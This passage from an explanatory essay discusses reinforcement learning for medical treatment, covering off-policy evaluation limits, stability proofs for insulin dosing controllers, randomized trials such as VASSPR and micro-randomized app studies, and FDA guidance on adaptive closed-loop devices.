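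This is a better question for offline learning, because doctors already differ widely in when they start the drug. But the estimated benefit was suspiciously large. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, compares it with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this means 38% would die with the drugs, with a range from about 35% to 42%. The guide adds that those trials may have missed a benefit that depends on timing, since some earlier analyses suggest that timing matters. The OVISS result therefore justifies running a trial, but not changing treatment everywhere.

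### Why records can't vouch for rare doses

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would have done, using records of decisions made under another policy. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

w = product over all steps of [probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the doctors took it]

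and the estimated value of the policy is the average of w × outcome.

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 1% of 10,000 patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone. The 100 patients who received it each get a weight of 100, and the other 9,900 get a weight of zero. If 80 of the 100 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, give or take about eight points, even though the database contains 10,000 patients. If no doctor gave the dose, the records can't be used to estimate its survival rate.

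The problem gets much worse when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions. If a deterministic policy has an 80% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, independently of the other steps, it agrees at all 18 steps for only 1.8% of patients, or 180 of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the expected number is 0.04 of 10,000. Hourly decisions would mean 72 steps, so the choice of time step affects the evaluation as well as the treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines this choice.

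Researchers can measure this loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199²/10,099 = 3.9. The estimate is about as reliable as one from four equally weighted patients, and the outcome of the patient with a weight of 100 largely determines it. Zhao recommends reporting this number together with several different estimates and a comparison with simple clinical rules.

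A different method fits a model to recorded outcomes and uses it to predict the outcomes of treatments missing from the records. Suppose 70% of patients survive at one unit of a drug and 80% at two, and no higher doses were recorded. A straight line through these points predicts 90% survival at three units and 100% at four. If the drug becomes toxic above two units, these predictions are wrong, but the model could still pass every calibration test on the recorded doses.

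*Doubly robust* methods combine a model with weighting and need only one of the two to be accurate, but they can't correct for information that is missing from both. Zhao therefore warns that agreement between estimators doesn't prove that their shared assumptions are true. Conservative learning algorithms, which avoid actions that are rare in the data, reduce the risk of extrapolation but can't correct for confounding. In the drug example above, both treatments were common, so such an algorithm would have had no reason to avoid either.

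A patient simulator learned from the records inherits these errors too. *Medical world models* (2026) notes that such a simulator can reduce the need for unsafe exploration, but can also amplify bias if it is wrong. A stability proof for the simulator would apply to real patients only with a bound on the simulator's error, and the records can't provide that bound for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

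### What a region of attraction could mean for a patient

Glucose control is one of the better candidates for a stability proof because glucose has a target range and a fairly well-understood response to insulin. A simple controller might aim for 110 and give (glucose − 110)/50 units at each decision, waiting until one dose has worked before giving the next. If each unit actually lowers the person's glucose by 70, every dose reverses the sign of the deviation from 110 and shrinks it to 40% of its size. The squared deviation is then a Lyapunov function, and glucose in the model converges to 110.

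But when glucose is 250, the controller gives 2.8 units of insulin, which lowers glucose to 54. To correct this, it would have to give −1.12 units, but a pump can't remove insulin. The proof is correct for the equations but not for the pump, because it leaves out this limit. It also doesn't account for the danger of glucose falling to 54, even if it later returns to 110.

A useful region would require that insulin already in the body can't take glucose below 70. If I is the active insulin in units and S the highest plausible sensitivity, the condition without food is

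glucose − S × I ≥ 70

A person with a glucose of 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin still active and a sensitivity between 50 and 70 is heading for a glucose between 40 and 60. Stopping the pump won't prevent this, but eating 15 grams of carbohydrate would bring the final value to between 100 and 120 if each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL. The state is therefore recoverable if the person is awake and can eat in time, but it may not be if they are asleep and alone. The state should include whether someone can help, and the region should be smaller at night.

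For sepsis, it isn't clear what should converge. A controller could keep raising the vasopressor dose to bring blood pressure back to its target while the infection gets worse. The FDA warns that a device that stabilizes a measured quantity can also hide a patient's decline by preventing the change that would have set off an alarm. A stability proof could still be useful for a limited task, such as keeping blood pressure within bounds during an infusion. It would not show that the patient is recovering, and nobody has a validated model of all the organs that sepsis can damage.

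The backup controller is often a person. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The recommendations may have been good, or the physicians may have trusted them too readily. The FDA calls trusting recommendations too readily *automation bias*, and says trainees may need to experience automation failures in practice sessions. A hospital could include some deliberately wrong doses in simulated cases and count how many the physicians reject.

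Daily approval works for a hospital's insulin plan. But an insulin pump that makes a decision every three minutes makes 480 a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. It needs an automatic run-time filter instead. If the pump's glucose sensor comes loose, a common fallback is to deliver insulin at a preset rate and alert the user. This protects the user only if the preset rate is safe with the insulin already active in the body and the user can respond in time.

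### Exploration with acceptable treatments

Clinical trials show that randomizing treatment is not always dangerous or unethical. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the VASSPR trial, which addresses the question that OVISS tried to answer from records. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between recommending an early and a late start to vasopressin, in periods whose order is random. The early threshold is a dose of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the late threshold is 0.4. Doctors may depart from the recommendation when a patient needs something else. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

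The randomization addresses the confounding in the drug example, because a patient's appearance no longer determines which recommendation applies. One threshold is below OVISS's 0.20 and the other is above the doctors' usual 0.37. If fewer patients die with the early threshold, the result will support starting earlier than doctors usually do, but it won't show that 0.20 is the best place to start.

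Health apps can randomize much more often. In a *micro-randomized trial*, an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a message, such as a suggestion to take a walk. An app that does this five times a day for six weeks makes 210 random decisions per person. Zhao credits the HeartSteps project with helping to establish both these trials and the use of contextual bandits. These are reinforcement learning algorithms that learn which action has the best immediate result in each situation. Other researchers have applied similar methods to stress, tooth brushing and taking medication.

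These trials did not require proof of a safe region, because every available action was acceptable. The worst likely result of an unhelpful message is that the person gets annoyed and ignores the next one. Zhao recommends that researchers report, as part of the policy, the conditions for sending a message and the limits on how often the app may send one. For example, an app should not suggest a walk to someone who is driving. Zhao also notes that these trials often measure a short-term response, such as steps after a message, which may not lead to better health.

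Insulin could allow similar exploration within narrow limits. At a glucose of 110 mg/dL, the bound calculated earlier permits up to 0.57 units, so a program could choose randomly between 0.4 and 0.5. At a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, the resulting glucose levels differ by only 5 mg/dL. If other influences make glucose vary with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, detecting this difference takes about 1,130 doses (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), or about a year at three such doses a day. Choosing between 0 and 0.5 units increases the difference to 25 mg/dL and reduces the number to about 46 doses, or 15 days. The number of doses needed falls with the square of the difference, so even a modestly larger safe range can make learning much faster.

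The argument's second premise therefore depends on which actions the program may choose. The program can explore without a stability proof if doctors would accept every action in every state where it is available, even when the action is repeated, but not if its options include 16 units of insulin.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers devices that measure a patient's response and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can use other methods that meet the legal requirements. It recommends that manufacturers consider the system's stability and robustness across the expected range of patients and disturbances when designing the controller. It also recommends that they describe and test every fallback mode and show that users can do what each mode requires.

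The guidance does not require a mathematical stability proof, and says that analytical methods can "sometimes" help evaluate stability. A company that uses such a method should explain why it suits the device, how its simplifying assumptions affect the result, and how the device's safety features and fallback modes compensate for the method's limitations. For the insulin controller above, the company would have to explain what happens when the equations produce a negative dose.

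Simulation can replace or supplement some animal and clinical tests if a company shows that the patient model is credible. The FDA says that companies will generally test a controller on a different model from the one they used to design it. This matters because a controller designed for a sensitivity of 50 will look good in any simulator where every patient has that sensitivity.

The guidance makes no specific recommendations about the machine-learning aspects of a device's design and advises companies to discuss these with the agency. It does ask companies to describe the model, how it was trained and how well the data represent the intended patients. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

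Once a policy has approval, a company generally has to make a new submission before it installs a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission. The FDA explains these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

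One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The company that makes it plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom the company previously had too little data. The company may install the new version if it passes the agreed tests. But if the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it needs a new submission, even though the plan included the retraining.

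Plans can also cover software that updates itself continuously or adapts to individual patients. The FDA says this adds complexity, and it suggests that companies define "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. A stability proof could be particularly useful for this. Suppose an insulin program is allowed to update its estimate of a person's sensitivity, but a separate filter always limits doses as if the sensitivity were 70. As with other run-time filters, the company then doesn't need a new proof after each update. It still needs to show that the person's real sensitivity never exceeds 70, and to stop automatic dosing if measurements suggest that it has.
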